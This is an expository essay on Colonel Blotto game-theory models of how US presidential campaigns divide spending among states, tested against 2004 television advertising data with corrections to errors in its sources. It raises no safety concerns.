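# Campaign spending and electoral votes in US presidential elections: the 2004 advertising pattern and the Blotto-game explanations

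## The Electoral College and the Colonel Blotto game

A US presidential election is a set of separate state contests, and each campaign has to decide how much to spend in each. States differ greatly in their number of electoral votes, but campaign spending does not closely follow those differences. Economists, political scientists and mathematicians have tried to explain why with the Colonel Blotto game, a model in which two sides with limited budgets compete for several prizes at once, in this case the states.

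### Electoral votes

Americans choose their president indirectly. Each state appoints electors, and a candidate needs the votes of a majority of the 538 electors, at least 270, to win. If nobody reaches 270, as in a 269–269 tie, the House of Representatives picks the president, with each state's delegation casting one vote (Congressional Research Service, *The Electoral College*, 2026).

A state has one electoral vote for each of its House seats, which are allocated by population, plus two for its senators, whatever its population. The District of Columbia has three electoral votes, and the National Archives' *Electoral College* treats it as a state for this purpose, so there are 51 contests.

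Small states have more electoral votes per person because every state gets two for its senators, whatever its population. Every state also has at least one House seat, so none has fewer than three electoral votes. In 2004 California had 53 House seats and 55 electoral votes, so its senators raised its total by less than 4%. Wyoming had one House seat and three electoral votes, so its senators tripled its total. FairVote's *Population vs. Electoral Votes*, which uses population estimates for 2008 and the same allocation of votes as in 2004, gives one electoral vote for every 177,556 people in Wyoming, compared with a national average of one for every 565,166. This imbalance matters to voters, but a campaign wins with electoral votes, so it is natural to compare its spending in a state with the state's *electoral-vote weight*, which is its electoral votes divided by 538.

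Forty-eight states and the District of Columbia give all their electoral votes to the candidate who wins the statewide popular vote, however small the margin. Because one side takes all the votes, it is plausible to compare each of these contests to a battlefield in the Blotto game. Maine and Nebraska instead give two votes to the statewide winner and one to the winner of each congressional district, which is how Maine split its votes three to one in 2016. The two states had nine electoral votes between them in 2004, too few to matter much in a national model.

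### The rules of the game

The French mathematician Émile Borel posed the problem in 1921. The colonel arrived later, with Gross and Wagner (1950), in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, a memorandum that the RAND research organisation prepared for the US Air Force. Their Blotto and his enemy each have a stock of forces and must divide it among several hills of different value. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, give a modern statement of the rules, which in campaign terms come to this:

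- Each party has a fixed budget and divides it among the same states, without seeing how the other party divides its own.
- In each state, the party that spends more wins the state's whole value. Equal spending gives each an even chance.
- A party's score is the sum of the values of the states it wins.
- Money left over is worth nothing.

If one party spends $x_i$ in state $i$, the other spends $y_i$, and the state is worth $v_i$ to both, the first party's score is the sum of $v_i$ over the states where $x_i > y_i$, plus, on average, half of $v_i$ for each state where $x_i = y_i$.

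Some of these rules fit a campaign better than others. The last is close to the truth, since a campaign has little use for its advertising budget after the election. The second is too simple, because a campaign doesn't win Ohio merely by outspending its opponent there by a dollar. A *winning rule* is the function that turns the two sides' spending in a state into each side's chance of winning it. The all-or-nothing version is the simplest. In other versions, spending more improves a side's chance of winning but never guarantees it. The rules also start both parties level in every state, which is unrealistic for American elections.

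The rules are simple, but the game is hard to solve. Gross and Wagner solved it for two hills with any budgets, three hills of different value with equal budgets, and any number of equal hills with equal budgets. The economist Brian Roberson extended the equal-hill case to unequal budgets only in 2006. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that exact formulas for the original game still exist only in special cases.

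### Why a predictable plan loses

A small example shows the main source of the difficulty. Suppose there are three states, with 5, 4 and 3 electoral votes, and each party has $12 million. The first party follows the *proportional rule*, spending $5 million, $4 million and $3 million in proportion to the states' electoral votes.

If the rival can foresee this, it spends nothing in the smallest state, $6.5 million in the largest and $5.5 million in the middle one. It loses the smallest state by a wide margin but narrowly wins the two larger ones, which gives it 9 of the 12 electoral votes even though both parties have the same amount of money.

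Every fixed division of the $12 million, including the proportional one, can be beaten by a rival who knows it. The rival gives up one state where the first party is spending money and uses what it saves to spend slightly more than the first party in each of the other two. Any two of these states have at least 7 of the 12 votes between them, so the rival always wins. The rival's own plan can be beaten in the same way. If it spends $6.5 million in the largest state, $5.5 million in the second largest and nothing in the smallest, the first party can spend $7 million in the largest and $5 million in the smallest, and win 8 votes.

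The solution is to be unpredictable by using a *mixed strategy*, which chooses among allocations at random with set probabilities. A pair of strategies, one for each party, is an *equilibrium* if neither party can gain by changing only its own. In the example, no pair of fixed plans is an equilibrium, but some pairs of mixed strategies are. Gross and Wagner found one in which each party's spending is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $10 million in the 5-vote state, zero to $8 million in the 4-vote state, and zero to $6 million in the 3-vote state.

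A rival can't exploit this. Each million dollars it spends in the largest state, up to ten million, raises its chance of winning there by a tenth, and a tenth of 5 votes is half a vote. A million in the middle state adds an eighth of 4 votes on average, and a million in the smallest adds a sixth of 3, both of which are also half a vote. So however the rival divides its $12 million, it wins at most 6 votes on average, half of the total.

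The three amounts must always add up to $12 million, which three separate random draws would not ensure. Gross and Wagner solved this with geometry. They inscribed a circle in a triangle with sides of 5, 4 and 3, raised a hemisphere over the circle, picked a random point on the hemisphere's surface, and projected it straight down into the triangle. Lines from that point to the corners divide the triangle into three smaller ones, one for each state, and each state's share of the budget equals its triangle's share of the total area. Because of a property of spheres, the point's distance from each side is equally likely to take any value from zero to the circle's diameter, so spending in each state is spread evenly over its range.

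Much of the literature works with the *distribution of spending in a single state*, which the technical papers call the "marginal distribution". It gives the probability of each level of spending in that state, regardless of spending in the others. In the example, average spending in the three states is $5 million, $4 million and $3 million, which matches the proportional rule exactly. But an election provides only one draw per party. A party playing this equilibrium will spend less than $1 million in the largest state one time in ten, so one party doing so would not be evidence against the model. However, because the two parties draw independently, both should spend that little there only one time in a hundred.

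Campaign managers presumably don't randomize their spending. Paarporn and Marden defend the assumption that they do by arguing that any opponent who can anticipate a fixed plan can exploit it, so what matters is what the other side can foresee. It is unclear how well this describes a campaign whose advertisements air for weeks, since each side can then watch the other and respond.

Parties don't always need to be unpredictable. If one of three states is worth more than the other two together, and budgets are equal, both parties spend everything in that state in Gross and Wagner's solution. And a party that can spend more than its rival's entire budget in every state at once can announce its plan and still win them all. Neither case resembles a presidential election. Schwartz, Loiseau and Sastry conclude in *The Heterogeneous Colonel Blotto Game* that no equilibrium in fixed plans exists in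 most cases of interest.

### What a state is worth, and to whom

The states in the example had *common values*, meaning that each state was worth the same to both parties, though some states were worth more than others. With *differing valuations*, the parties value the same state differently. For example, one party might care more about holding a state it regards as its own than the state's electoral votes warrant, while the other party considers only the votes.

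If the two parties agree on how much each state is worth, one party's gain is the other's loss, and every equilibrium gives a party the same average score. If they disagree, both can do well at once by winning the states they each care about more, and Kovenock and Roberson show that the same game can then have several equilibria with different payoffs.

The literature does not use "heterogeneous" and "asymmetric" consistently. Kovenock and Roberson call values "heterogeneous" when they vary across battlefields and "asymmetric" when they vary across players. Schwartz and colleagues use "heterogeneous" in their title for values common to all players, and they call players with unequal budgets "asymmetric". In *A Genetic Algorithm approach to Asymmetrical Blotto Games with Heterogeneous Valuations*, Vié (2021) uses "heterogeneous" for valuations that may vary across both battlefields and players.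 Thomas, in *N-Dimensional Blotto Game with Asymmetric Battlefield Values*, uses "asymmetric" for values that vary only between battlefields. A reader who sees campaign spending explained by a "heterogeneous" Blotto game therefore has to check whether the values vary across battlefields, players or both, because the two kinds of variation give different reasons for spending to depart from electoral votes.

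### The most votes, or a majority

The score in the standard game is the total number of electoral votes won, so a party that plays well maximizes its average total. Real candidates want 270 and have no use for more. These aims can conflict. A plan that always yields 265 electoral votes never wins the presidency, even though its average is higher than that of a plan with an even chance of 280 or 240, which wins half the time.

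Borel's original problem, with three equal points to capture and equal forces, already had this ambiguity. Young (1978), in *A Tactical Lobbying Game*, points out that it fits either the aim of capturing the most points on average or that of having the best chance of capturing a majority. The two aims are equivalent in this case because, ties aside, each side always captures one point or two, so raising the average also raises the chance of a majority. They are generally not equivalent when the points differ in value or there are more of them.

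The two objectives also lead to different spending in the three-state example, even with the same states and budgets. A majority of the 12 electoral votes is 7, and any two of the three states supply it, even the two smallest. To a party that cares only about winning, the 3-vote state is therefore as useful as the 5-vote state. The game becomes Borel's, with three equal prizes, and in its standard solution each party spends an average of $4 million in every state instead of $5 million, $4 million and $3 million.

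Schwartz and colleagues cite US presidential elections as an example of a majority contest, but they solve the game in which players maximize their total. *Fast, optimal, and dynamic electoral campaign budgeting* (Valles and Beaglehole, 2024) likewise models presidential campaigns as maximizing their average number of electoral votes, which is related to winning but not the same. The substitution is understandable because the total can be calculated by adding up the states, while the chance of a majority can't. Young also found that some games with a win-or-lose aim have no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. Still, it is an assumption that campaigns maximize electoral votes, and it could be responsible for some of the mismatch between model and data.

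### The question

The simplest assumptions are that a state is worth its electoral votes to both parties and that each party wants as many electoral votes as possible. Under these assumptions, average spending in the three-state example follows electoral votes exactly. Television advertising in the 2004 campaign did not. In the last weeks, more than a quarter of the money went to Florida, which had 5% of the electoral votes, while California and Texas, with 17% between them, got almost none.

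A large part of the explanation for the advertising pattern must be that everyone knew how California and Texas were going to vote. The Congressional Research Service notes that voters in a populous state may get less attention if campaigns believe the state is uncompetitive. The basic Blotto game leaves this out, because it gives neither party an advantage in any state before the spending starts. Known outcomes in some states also do not explain how the money should divide among the states that were in doubt, or why Florida's share of the money was so much larger than its share of the electoral votes.

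## Where television money went in 2004

In 2004 President George W. Bush, a Republican, ran for re-election against Senator John Kerry, a Democrat. FairVote's *Who Picks the President?* lists spending on television advertising by state from 26 September to election day, 2 November. The total was $237.4 million, which includes ads by the candidates, the parties and allied groups. FairVote is an advocacy group that objects to how few states get attention in presidential elections, but it took the advertising figures from CNN's website.

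### Spending by state

The table shows FairVote's figures alongside the electoral votes from the National Archives' *2004 Electoral College Results*. It lists the twelve states that received the most money, then four large states that received little or nothing.

| State | Electoral votes | Electoral-vote weight | Share of spending | Dollars per electoral vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 27 | 5.0% | 27.1% | $2,381,000 |
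| Ohio | 20 | 3.7% | 19.9% | $2,363,000 |
| Pennsylvania | 21 | 3.9% | 15.5% | $1,753,000 |
| Wisconsin | 10 | 1.9% | 6.1% | $1,447,000 |
| Michigan | 17 | 3.2% | 5.7% | $795,000 |
| Minnesota | 10 | 1.9% | 4.5% | $1,073,000 |
| Iowa | 7 | 1.3% | 4.0% | $1,345,000 |
| Nevada | 5 | 0.9% | 3.6% | $1,719,000 |
| New Mexico | 5 | 0.9% | 3.4% | $1,619,000 |
| Colorado | 9 | 1.7% | 3.0% | $779,000 |
| New Hampshire | 4 | 0.7% | 1.9% | $1,152,000 |
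| Missouri | 11 | 2.0% | 1.0% | $215,000 |
| New York | 31 | 5.8% | 0.01% | $1,066 |
| Texas | 34 | 6.3% | $127 in all | $4 |
| California | 55 | 10.2% | 0 | $0 |
| Illinois | 21 | 3.9% | 0 | $0 |

Under the proportional rule, every state would have received about $441,000 per electoral vote. West Virginia, which had five votes, came within $1,400 of that, but hardly any other state was close. Florida received more than five times as much per vote. The rule would have given California $24 million in total and Texas $15 million.

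Twenty-three states had no ads in these weeks, while Texas had one and New York had six. Together those 25 states had 283 electoral votes, more than the 270 needed to elect a president. California was one of the states with no ads, but in 2000 Bush and the Republican National Committee (RNC) spent $11.5 million on television there, according to the Brennan Center. His opponent, Al Gore, spent nothing and won the state by 12 points.

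For spending to match electoral votes, 70% of the money would have to move to a different state, mostly to states the campaigns ignored. Among just the first eleven states in the table, from Florida to New Hampshire, only 16% would have to move. This suggests that the choice of which states to contest accounts for most of the mismatch, although the comparison favors the proportional rule because it selects states by where the money went.

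Nearly all of the remaining unexplained 16% is extra money spent in Florida and Ohio. Among the eleven states, Pennsylvania and Nevada received roughly their share in proportion to electoral votes, while Michigan received less than half of its share. The number of electoral votes alone doesn't explain these differences, because Michigan had more than three times as many as Nevada but received less than half as much money per electoral vote.

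### The two parties

The two sides distributed their money in much the same way. The next table gives the share of each side's spending that went to the five states with the most advertising, first including all allies and then counting only ads under the candidates' own names.

| State | Democratic side | Republican side | Kerry | Bush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 28.1% | 25.4% | 26.4% | 26.9% |
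| Ohio | 18.9% | 22.4% | 17.6% | 17.8% |
| Pennsylvania | 14.7% | 16.2% | 16.4% | 17.1% |
| Wisconsin | 6.2% | 5.9% | 6.2% | 5.3% |
| Michigan | 5.6% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 7.8% |

Moving about 8% of the Republican side's money between states would have reproduced the Democratic side's distribution. For the candidates' own ads, the figure is only about 4%. Such similar distributions are hard to explain if the two parties randomized independently. The larger differences come from the parties' committees and outside groups, which FairVote counts together. Those on the Democratic side put 30% of their money into Florida, while those on the Republican side put 23% there and favored Ohio.

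The totals differed more. The Democratic side spent about $134 million and the Republican side about $105 million, even though each candidate had accepted the same public grant of $74.6 million for the general election. The Federal Election Commission, which administers campaign-finance law, reported the grant in a 2005 press release, *2004 Presidential Campaign Finance Activity Summarized*. Ads under the candidates' own names account for only $8 million of the $29 million gap, and ads by their allies account for the rest.

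The law let parties and other groups spend unlimited amounts supporting a candidate if they acted independently of the candidate. The FEC reports that the Democratic National Committee (DNC) spent $120 million this way in the 2004 campaign, while the Republican National Committee (RNC) spent $18.2 million. The Republicans relied more on ads whose cost was split between party and candidate. Franz, Rivlin and Goldstein, in *Much More of the Same*, explain that the campaigns considered this legal if the ad also mentioned a party's other politicians, for example by attacking "John Kerry and liberals in Congress". The RNC spent $45.8 million on such ads and the DNC $24 million. Some of the money that FairVote lists under the candidates' names is probably party money spent on these shared ads.

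Kerry received his grant after the Democratic convention in late July, five weeks before Bush received his, so he had to make the same sum last longer. He bought few ads in August. Franz and colleagues found that the DNC's independent spending paid for two-thirds of the ads on his side that month. The Los Angeles Times' *In Final Days, Kerry TV Ads Flood Airwaves in Ohio, Florida* reports that he saved money in August for the end of the campaign, and that he was outspending Bush in Ohio and Florida in the closing weeks.

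The Democratic side had about 56% of the money in these weeks, so a Blotto model that gives the parties equal budgets because their grants were equal would be wrong about this period. Treating each side as one player is also a simplification, since the law forbade the independent groups from coordinating their spending with the candidate they supported.

### How the field narrowed

The campaign was near its narrowest during the five and a half weeks that FairVote covered. In July the Los Angeles Times' *Kerry Camp Dominates in Ads* described an advertising war in a shifting list of 21 states. PBS NewsHour's *campaign ad watch*, drawing on a study by the University of Wisconsin Advertising Project, reported that both campaigns were targeting the same 17 to 20 states but different kinds of voters within them. The project tracked political ads in all 210 of the country's television markets,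 each of which is the area served by one group of local stations. Over the whole campaign it found presidential ads in 94 markets, in 21 states.

Kerry had tried to compete in more states. Sidoti, an Associated Press reporter, wrote in October that Kerry's campaign had spent millions in the spring and summer on Republican-leaning states such as Virginia, Louisiana, Arizona and Arkansas. It had also advertised in North Carolina after he chose John Edwards, one of the state's senators, as his running mate. Three weeks before the election, Kerry and his party had no ads running in any of these states and had also stopped advertising in Missouri. Bush had nearly stopped advertising in Washington state.

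That left fourteen states: the first eleven in the table above, plus Maine, Oregon and West Virginia. They had 28% of the electoral votes and received 97% of the money in FairVote's data. On the eve of the election, the Associated Press counted ten states where the campaigns were still concentrating. It estimated that the Democrats had "all but wasted" about $40 million in states they had hoped to contest but later gave up.

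Within the contested states, some places saw far more ads than others. TVWeek's *Study Identifies Hot Political Markets* (2004) reports the Wisconsin project's finding that about 87% of presidential ads in the two weeks ending 7 October ran in 50 markets, which had 27% of the electorate. Of those markets, 44 were in ten states. The number of ads could also differ greatly across a state border. In the last week of the campaign, stations serving Racine, Wisconsin, carried 2,224 presidential ads. Franz and colleagues counted none in the entire year in Waukegan, Illinois, thirty miles to the south.

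The campaigns kept changing where they advertised until the end, according to FairVote's weekly figures. Kerry spent $540,000 in Colorado in the week of 17 October, $181,000 the next week, and $5,000 in the last three days. Bush stopped advertising in Washington state after 23 October.

The DNC made up for Kerry's late spending cuts in Michigan, but nobody did so in Oregon. The Bangor Daily News reported late in the campaign that he was cutting his spending in both states as a show of confidence. In Michigan his own spending fell sharply, but he and the DNC together spent about $206,000 a day in the last three days, compared with $192,000 a day in the week of 17 October.

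Hawaii and Arkansas, which had no ads in FairVote's data before 24 October, each received around $400,000 of advertising in the last ten days of the campaign. These sums are small, but they suggest that campaigns were still revising their views of which states were in doubt.

### Limits of the data

FairVote's figures cover less than half of the year's presidential television spending. Daily Research News Online's *Boom in US Political Ad Spend* (2004) reports that the monitoring firm TNS Media Intelligence estimated local television spending at $546.6 million between 3 March and 28 October. Figures for the whole period would be somewhat less concentrated, because they would include the states that Kerry advertised in and then abandoned.

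The state figures also leave out national cable, which reached voters in California and Texas as well as Florida. The Center for Public Integrity's *Silent Partners* reports that Swift Boat Veterans for Truth, a group that attacked Kerry's Vietnam War record, spent nearly $585,000 on cable channels on a single day in September, just before FairVote's period. But TNS put total cable spending at only $24.5 million, or about four and a half cents for every dollar spent on local television. If the ratio was the same in the last weeks, and California's share of cable spending matched its share of the population, the state received the equivalent of $24,000 per electoral vote, a hundredth of Florida's figure.

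Some of Florida's prominence in the spending figures comes from ad prices. The state had 27% of the spending but 22% of the ads, since an ad cost about $1,160 on average there and only $525 in Iowa. By ads per electoral vote, Florida ranked fifth, behind Iowa, New Mexico, Wisconsin and Ohio. Its share of candidate visits, which doesn't depend on ad prices, was 21%, still about four times its share of electoral votes. By any of these measures, the campaigns gave California, Texas, New York and Illinois almost nothing.

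FairVote's dollar figures are probably estimates by one firm, the Campaign Media Analysis Group (CMAG), a part of TNS. FairVote credits only CNN's website, but its amounts for the candidates and national parties in Florida and Ohio for the week of 17 October match, after rounding, all eight CMAG figures that the Los Angeles Times published. CMAG followed only the 100 largest markets, so FairVote's figures are likely to be too low for states where many people live in smaller markets.

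Assigning ads to states can also be difficult because markets cross state borders. FairVote shows no spending in New Jersey, but viewers in the south of the state saw a great many ads on Philadelphia stations that the campaigns had meant for Pennsylvania. An FEC analysis of CMAG's data found that markets wholly inside one battleground state accounted for 54% of the estimated cost of the presidential candidates' ads, including those for the primaries. Five of these markets were in Florida, including Miami, Tampa and Orlando, so the state's total is unlikely to be far off.

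FairVote's breakdown by party also has mistakes. Its Republican table puts $697,329 of Bush's spending in Maryland and none in Maine. Two other breakdowns in the same document put the money in Maine, and its count of ads shows 4,515 in Maine and none in Maryland, so Maine must be right. The error led FairVote to name Maine as a state that Democrats contested and Republicans ignored, though Bush spent a little less than half as much there as Kerry and his allies.

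In Missouri, the summary lists $1,965,989 for Kerry's allies, but the weekly entries add up to $1,065,989. With the lower figure, the Republican side spent more in the state. In Ohio, two Republican groups have the same entry, $1,569,826, for the same week. One of them is almost certainly a copying error, because removing it brings the sum of the entries to within $53,000 of FairVote's total for Ohio. Ohio's share of Republican spending would then be about 21% instead of 22.4%, closer to its share of Democratic spending.

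The published totals for the two parties add up to about $1.2 million more than the state totals, a difference of half a percent of the money. None of these errors changes the overall pattern, but they make small differences between the parties in a single state weak evidence of different priorities.

### Vié's electoral votes

Vié uses the 2004 campaign to motivate a Blotto model, but gives Florida 29 electoral votes and Texas 38, the numbers that applied from the 2012 election, after the 2010 census. In 2004 Florida had 27 and Texas 34, according to the National Archives. California had 55 both times. The corrections make Florida's spending look slightly more out of proportion and the neglect of Texas slightly less striking, so they do not undermine Vié's point. They matter more for the paper's graph of spending shares against electoral votes if it uses the later numbers throughout, because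 the census changed the totals of many states. Ohio, for instance, went from 20 to 18.

Vié also writes that both parties spent almost 30% of their advertising budgets in Florida. That is about right for the Democrats, at 28%, but the Republican share was closer to 25%.

Vié cites the FEC press release with the public grant figures as the source for the graph, but that release has no advertising data by state. Its text gives national totals, and its five tables cover overall campaign finances, money raised and spent in the primaries, the history of public funding, and Kerry's transfers to party committees. The overall table, *Presidential Campaign Receipts*, has one national figure for each category. The primary spending table, *Presidential Pre-Nomination Campaign Disbursements*, divides each candidate's spending by type of expense. Vié's graph must therefore rest on another source. FairVote's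 state advertising figures broadly agree with the shares in the paper, but Vié does not cite them.

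## Blotto with electoral votes as the values

In the simplest Blotto model of a presidential campaign, the two parties have equal budgets and each state is worth its electoral votes to both. The example with states of 5, 4 and 3 votes was a small case of this model. The same kind of solution works for all 51 contests and is specific enough to check against the 2004 advertising figures.

### Spending in a single state

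Let $w$ be a state's share of the 538 electoral votes. In equilibrium, the fraction of its budget that a party spends in that state is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $2w$, so the average is $w$. For Florida, with 27 votes, the range is zero to 10% of the budget and the average is 5%. For Wyoming, with three votes, the range is zero to 1.1%.

A rival can't beat this plan, for the same reason as in the three-state example. The computer scientists Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, give the general argument. A rival that spends a share $y$ of its own budget in the state, with $y$ no larger than $2w$, wins it with probability $y/2w$, so its average gain, as a share of all electoral votes, is

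$$w \times \frac{y}{2w} = \frac{y}{2}.$$

Up to a limit of $2w$ per state, a given share of the rival's budget wins the same number of electoral votes on average in any state. With 1% of its budget, the rival can have a 10% chance of winning Florida's 27 votes or a 90% chance of winning Wyoming's three. Either way, it wins about 2.7 votes on average, or 0.5% of the total. Spending more than $2w$ in a state wins nothing extra, and the rival's spending shares add up to one, so it wins at most half of the electoral votes on average.

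The spread has to be even because a rival could exploit any bunching. If a party spent just under 4% of its budget in Florida unusually often, the rival could spend 4% there and win more often than the money would normally allow.

The ceiling of $2w$ holds in every equilibrium of this model. Laslier and Picard (2000) proved this for battlefields of equal value in *Distributive politics*, where two parties each propose a way to divide one euro among a number of voters, and each voter supports the party that offers more. No equilibrium gives a voter more than twice the average share. Their reasoning also works for states of unequal value. A party that sometimes went above the ceiling would waste money against a rival that spreads its spending evenly, and would win less than half of the votes on average. That can't happen in equilibrium when budgets are equal.

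Laslier and Picard suspected that spending below the ceiling must also be evenly spread, but could not prove it in general. Schwartz and colleagues later proved it for unequal values, provided at least three battlefields share each value. The Electoral College didn't meet that condition in 2004, since California was the only state with 55 votes.

The ceiling is the more useful prediction for a single election. In *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game*, Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski (2024) studied a version in which players allocate whole units. They found that any allocation giving each battlefield at most twice its fair share has a positive probability in some equilibrium. One party's spending in one year can therefore contradict the theory by exceeding a ceiling, but is unlikely to contradict it otherwise.

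### Making the states add up

As in the three-state example, the hard part is making every draw use exactly the whole budget while keeping the amounts drawn for each state evenly spread. A party that draws a large amount for Florida must draw less for other states.

*The Colonel Blotto game*, Roberson's doctoral dissertation, treats linking spending across states within the budget as a separate problem from finding the distribution of spending in each state. The two can be separated because a party's average number of electoral votes depends only on the state-by-state distributions. Many ways of linking the states respect the budget, and any of them will work.

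Gross and Wagner extended their triangle method to larger numbers of equal states by using a regular polygon with one side per state. The party picks a random point as before and divides its budget in proportion to the point's distances from the sides. For three equal states, they also found very different solutions, including one that spreads the allocations over ever smaller hexagons in a snowflake pattern. Weinstein, in *Two notes on the blotto game*, found another that needs only a one-dimensional set of allocations.

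Each draw in the polygon method is one point in a circle, so, as Laslier and Picard point out, knowing a party's spending in two states is enough to work out the rest. States on neighboring sides of the polygon tend to receive similar amounts, and when they receive a lot, a state on the far side receives little. The allocations are moderately unequal. On average, the fifth of states that receive the least get about 5% of the money, and the fifth that receive the most get about 35%.

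A regular polygon has equal sides, so it can't represent states with different numbers of electoral votes. RAND's *The Symmetric Blotto Game*, an extension of Gross and Wagner's memorandum, had given a method for the general equal-budget case. In 2018 Thomas published a more geometric method that uses an irregular polygon. Each side's length is proportional to a state's electoral votes, and every side touches the same circle. The rest of the procedure is the same as for the triangle.

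Such a polygon exists only for some lists of values. The circle touches each side at one point, which cuts the side into two pieces. The two pieces that meet at a corner always have the same length. Thomas's condition is therefore that the states can be arranged in a ring, and each state's value split into two parts, so that neighboring parts match:

$$w_n = t_n + t_{n+1}, \qquad t_n \geq 0.$$

No state can therefore be worth more than its two neighbors in the ring combined. With an even number of states, the two sets of alternate sides must also have the same total length, so finding an arrangement is similar to dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums.

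The electoral votes used in 2004 and 2008 meet the condition. Thomas arranges all 51 contests in a ring, with California (55 votes) between Texas (34) and New York (31). Of California's votes, 26 match part of Texas's total and 29 match part of New York's. In this arrangement, a party that draws a small amount for California also tends to draw small amounts for Texas and New York.

Thomas also gives a case where the method fails, with seven battlefields worth 1, 2, 3, 109, 110, 111 and 325. No ring works because the largest is worth more than any two others together. An equilibrium with evenly spread spending still exists. Perchet, Rigollet and Le Gouic (2022), in *An Algorithmic Solution to the Blotto Game using Multi-marginal Couplings*, proved that with equal budgets the states can be linked whenever no state is worth more than half of the total. Thomas's example meets this condition,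 since the total is 661 and 325 is just under half of it.

Bichler and Ghosh use a simpler way of linking that avoids the ring. A party can combine states into at most three blocs, none worth more than half of the total, then draw an amount for each bloc and divide it among the bloc's states in proportion to their values. Gross and Wagner's triangle works for the three blocs. A party can therefore be unpredictable enough to avoid exploitation by randomizing only between blocs and following the proportional rule within each.

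### Thomas's swing states

Thomas applied the irregular polygon to presidential campaigns using eleven swing states from the 2012 election. A computer simulation generated the allocations by drawing random points on the sphere.

In this equilibrium, average spending per electoral vote is the same in every state. Laslier, in *Party objectives in the "Divide a dollar" electoral competition*, similarly found that with three groups of voters of unequal size, parties that maximize their expected number of votes treat all individuals alike on average. But any single draw can be far from the average. Thomas found that the simulated allocations, weighted by the states' values, were less equal than earlier work had suggested and depended more strongly on those values.

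The model therefore allows large differences in spending per electoral vote, even though it puts no extra value on the favored states. But Thomas's simulation can't explain why campaigns ignore most of the country, because it starts with the states they contest.

### The test on all 51 contests

The next table compares the ceilings with the 2004 advertising shares for the eleven states that received the most money. Its last column shows what the ceilings would be if the parties competed only for the sixteen states that received more than $1 million.

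| State | Share of spending | Ceiling, all 51 contests | Ceiling, 16 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 27.1% | 10.0% | 31.2% |
| Ohio | 19.9% | 7.4% | 23.1% |
| Pennsylvania | 15.5% | 7.8% | 24.3% |
| Wisconsin | 6.1% | 3.7% | 11.6% |
| Michigan | 5.7% | 6.3% | 19.7% |
| Minnesota | 4.5% | 3.7% | 11.6% |
| Iowa | 4.0% | 2.6% | 8.1% |
| Nevada | 3.6% | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| New Mexico | 3.4% | 1.9% | 5.8% |
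| Colorado | 3.0% | 3.3% | 10.4% |
| New Hampshire | 1.9% | 1.5% | 4.6% |

The national model clearly fails. Florida received 27% of the money, although its ceiling was 10%, and nine of these eleven states exceeded their ceilings. High advertising prices can't explain Florida's excess, because its shares of ads and candidate visits were also more than twice the ceiling.

The Democratic side's larger budget doesn't account for it either. In Bichler and Ghosh's solution for unequal budgets, the richer party plays as before. The poorer party has some chance, here 22%, of spending nothing in a given state. Otherwise it spends a random amount, with every amount up to the richer party's ceiling equally likely. In Florida that ceiling would have been about $13 million, but the Democratic side spent about $38 million there and the Republican side about $27 million.

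The model also fails to explain the neglected states. With equal budgets, each party's spending in California should be uniformly distributed between zero and 20% of its budget. Each party would then have a one in a hundred chance of spending less than a hundredth of that maximum, and the chance of both doing so would be one in ten thousand. Neither party spent anything there in 2004. If the Republicans had the smaller budget, it would be unsurprising for them to spend nothing, but still very unlikely for the Democrats.

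Because a party can link its spending across states, it might neglect California, Texas and New York in the same draw. But however it links its spending, it can't neglect all 25 states that received little or nothing in 2004. Even if it spent the maximum in the other 26 contests, which had 255 electoral votes, it would have 5% of its budget left over.

Advertising was also concentrated in 2000. *Gaming the Electoral College* (Columbia News, 2010) reports a finding by Brett Gordon, a Columbia professor, that a third of the population was exposed to more than 90% of campaign advertising in 2000 and 2004. In the model, states with a third of the electoral votes can receive at most two-thirds of the money. States' shares of population and electoral votes differ, but by far too little to account for this gap.

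Giving extra value to large states, as the 3/2's rule does, would raise Florida's ceiling, but it would also raise the amount the parties should spend in California.

### The sixteen states with money

A defender of the model could reply that the game covered only the states in doubt. Sixteen states received more than $1 million each: the first eleven in the table, plus Maine, Missouri, Oregon, Washington and West Virginia. Together they had 173 electoral votes and received more than 98% of the money. If these were the only battlefields, Florida would have 15.6% of the votes at stake, and its ceiling would be 31%.

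All the amounts in the table are then possible. Florida's share is high but not extraordinary, since a party would spend at least a quarter of its budget there about one time in five, and both parties would do so about one time in 25.

This is weak support for the model, because the sixteen states were chosen by looking at where the money went. Narrowing the list raises the ceilings. With only the first eleven states, Florida's ceiling would be 40%. A fair test would need a list of battlefields made before the spending began, but the campaigns' own lists kept changing.

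The similarity between the parties is harder to reconcile with the model. In equilibrium the two parties draw their allocations independently, so they should often spend different amounts in the same state. Each party's spending in a state is spread evenly between zero and $2w$, which makes the average gap between them $2w/3$. Across all the states, these gaps add up to two-thirds of a budget. Moving a dollar from one state to another narrows the gap in both, so on average one party would have to move a third of its money to match the other's allocation. This figure is the same for any number of states and however a party's spending in one state is related to its spending in the others.

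In 2004 the figure was only about 8% for the two sides as a whole and 4% for ads under the candidates' own names. The candidates' own ads are the better test, because the candidates' totals were closer to each other than the two sides' totals were. The shares that Kerry and Bush put into Florida differed by half a percentage point. If both had drawn at random from a range of zero to 31%, they would have come that close about 3% of the time. In Ohio their shares differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the corresponding chance is about 2%. These probabilities can't be multiplied, because spending in one state affects spending in the others, but independent draws remain a poor explanation. The close match also gives little sign that the candidates valued the states differently.

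A more natural explanation for the similarity between the campaigns' plans is that both saw similar polls and reached similar conclusions about which states mattered. The basic model leaves this out.

### Randomizing in a campaign that happens once

The meaning of a mixed strategy isn't obvious when a campaign is run only once, but a 2004 article in Slate interpreted it literally, as choosing at random. Suppose that on the eve of the election Bush needs both Florida and Ohio to win and has a 50% chance in each. He and Kerry can each make one more visit, which raises the visitor's chance of winning that state by ten percentage points. If they visit the same state, the visits cancel out and Bush wins the election with probability 25%. If they visit different states, his chance is 24%. Bush therefore wants to go where Kerry goes, and Kerry wants to avoid him, so each should flip a coin to choose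 a state.

Slate notes that the coin is useful only if the candidates move at the same time. If Kerry flipped his coin a week earlier, Bush could see where he went and follow. Television advertising is closer to this case, since newspapers published estimates of both sides' spending by state during the campaign.

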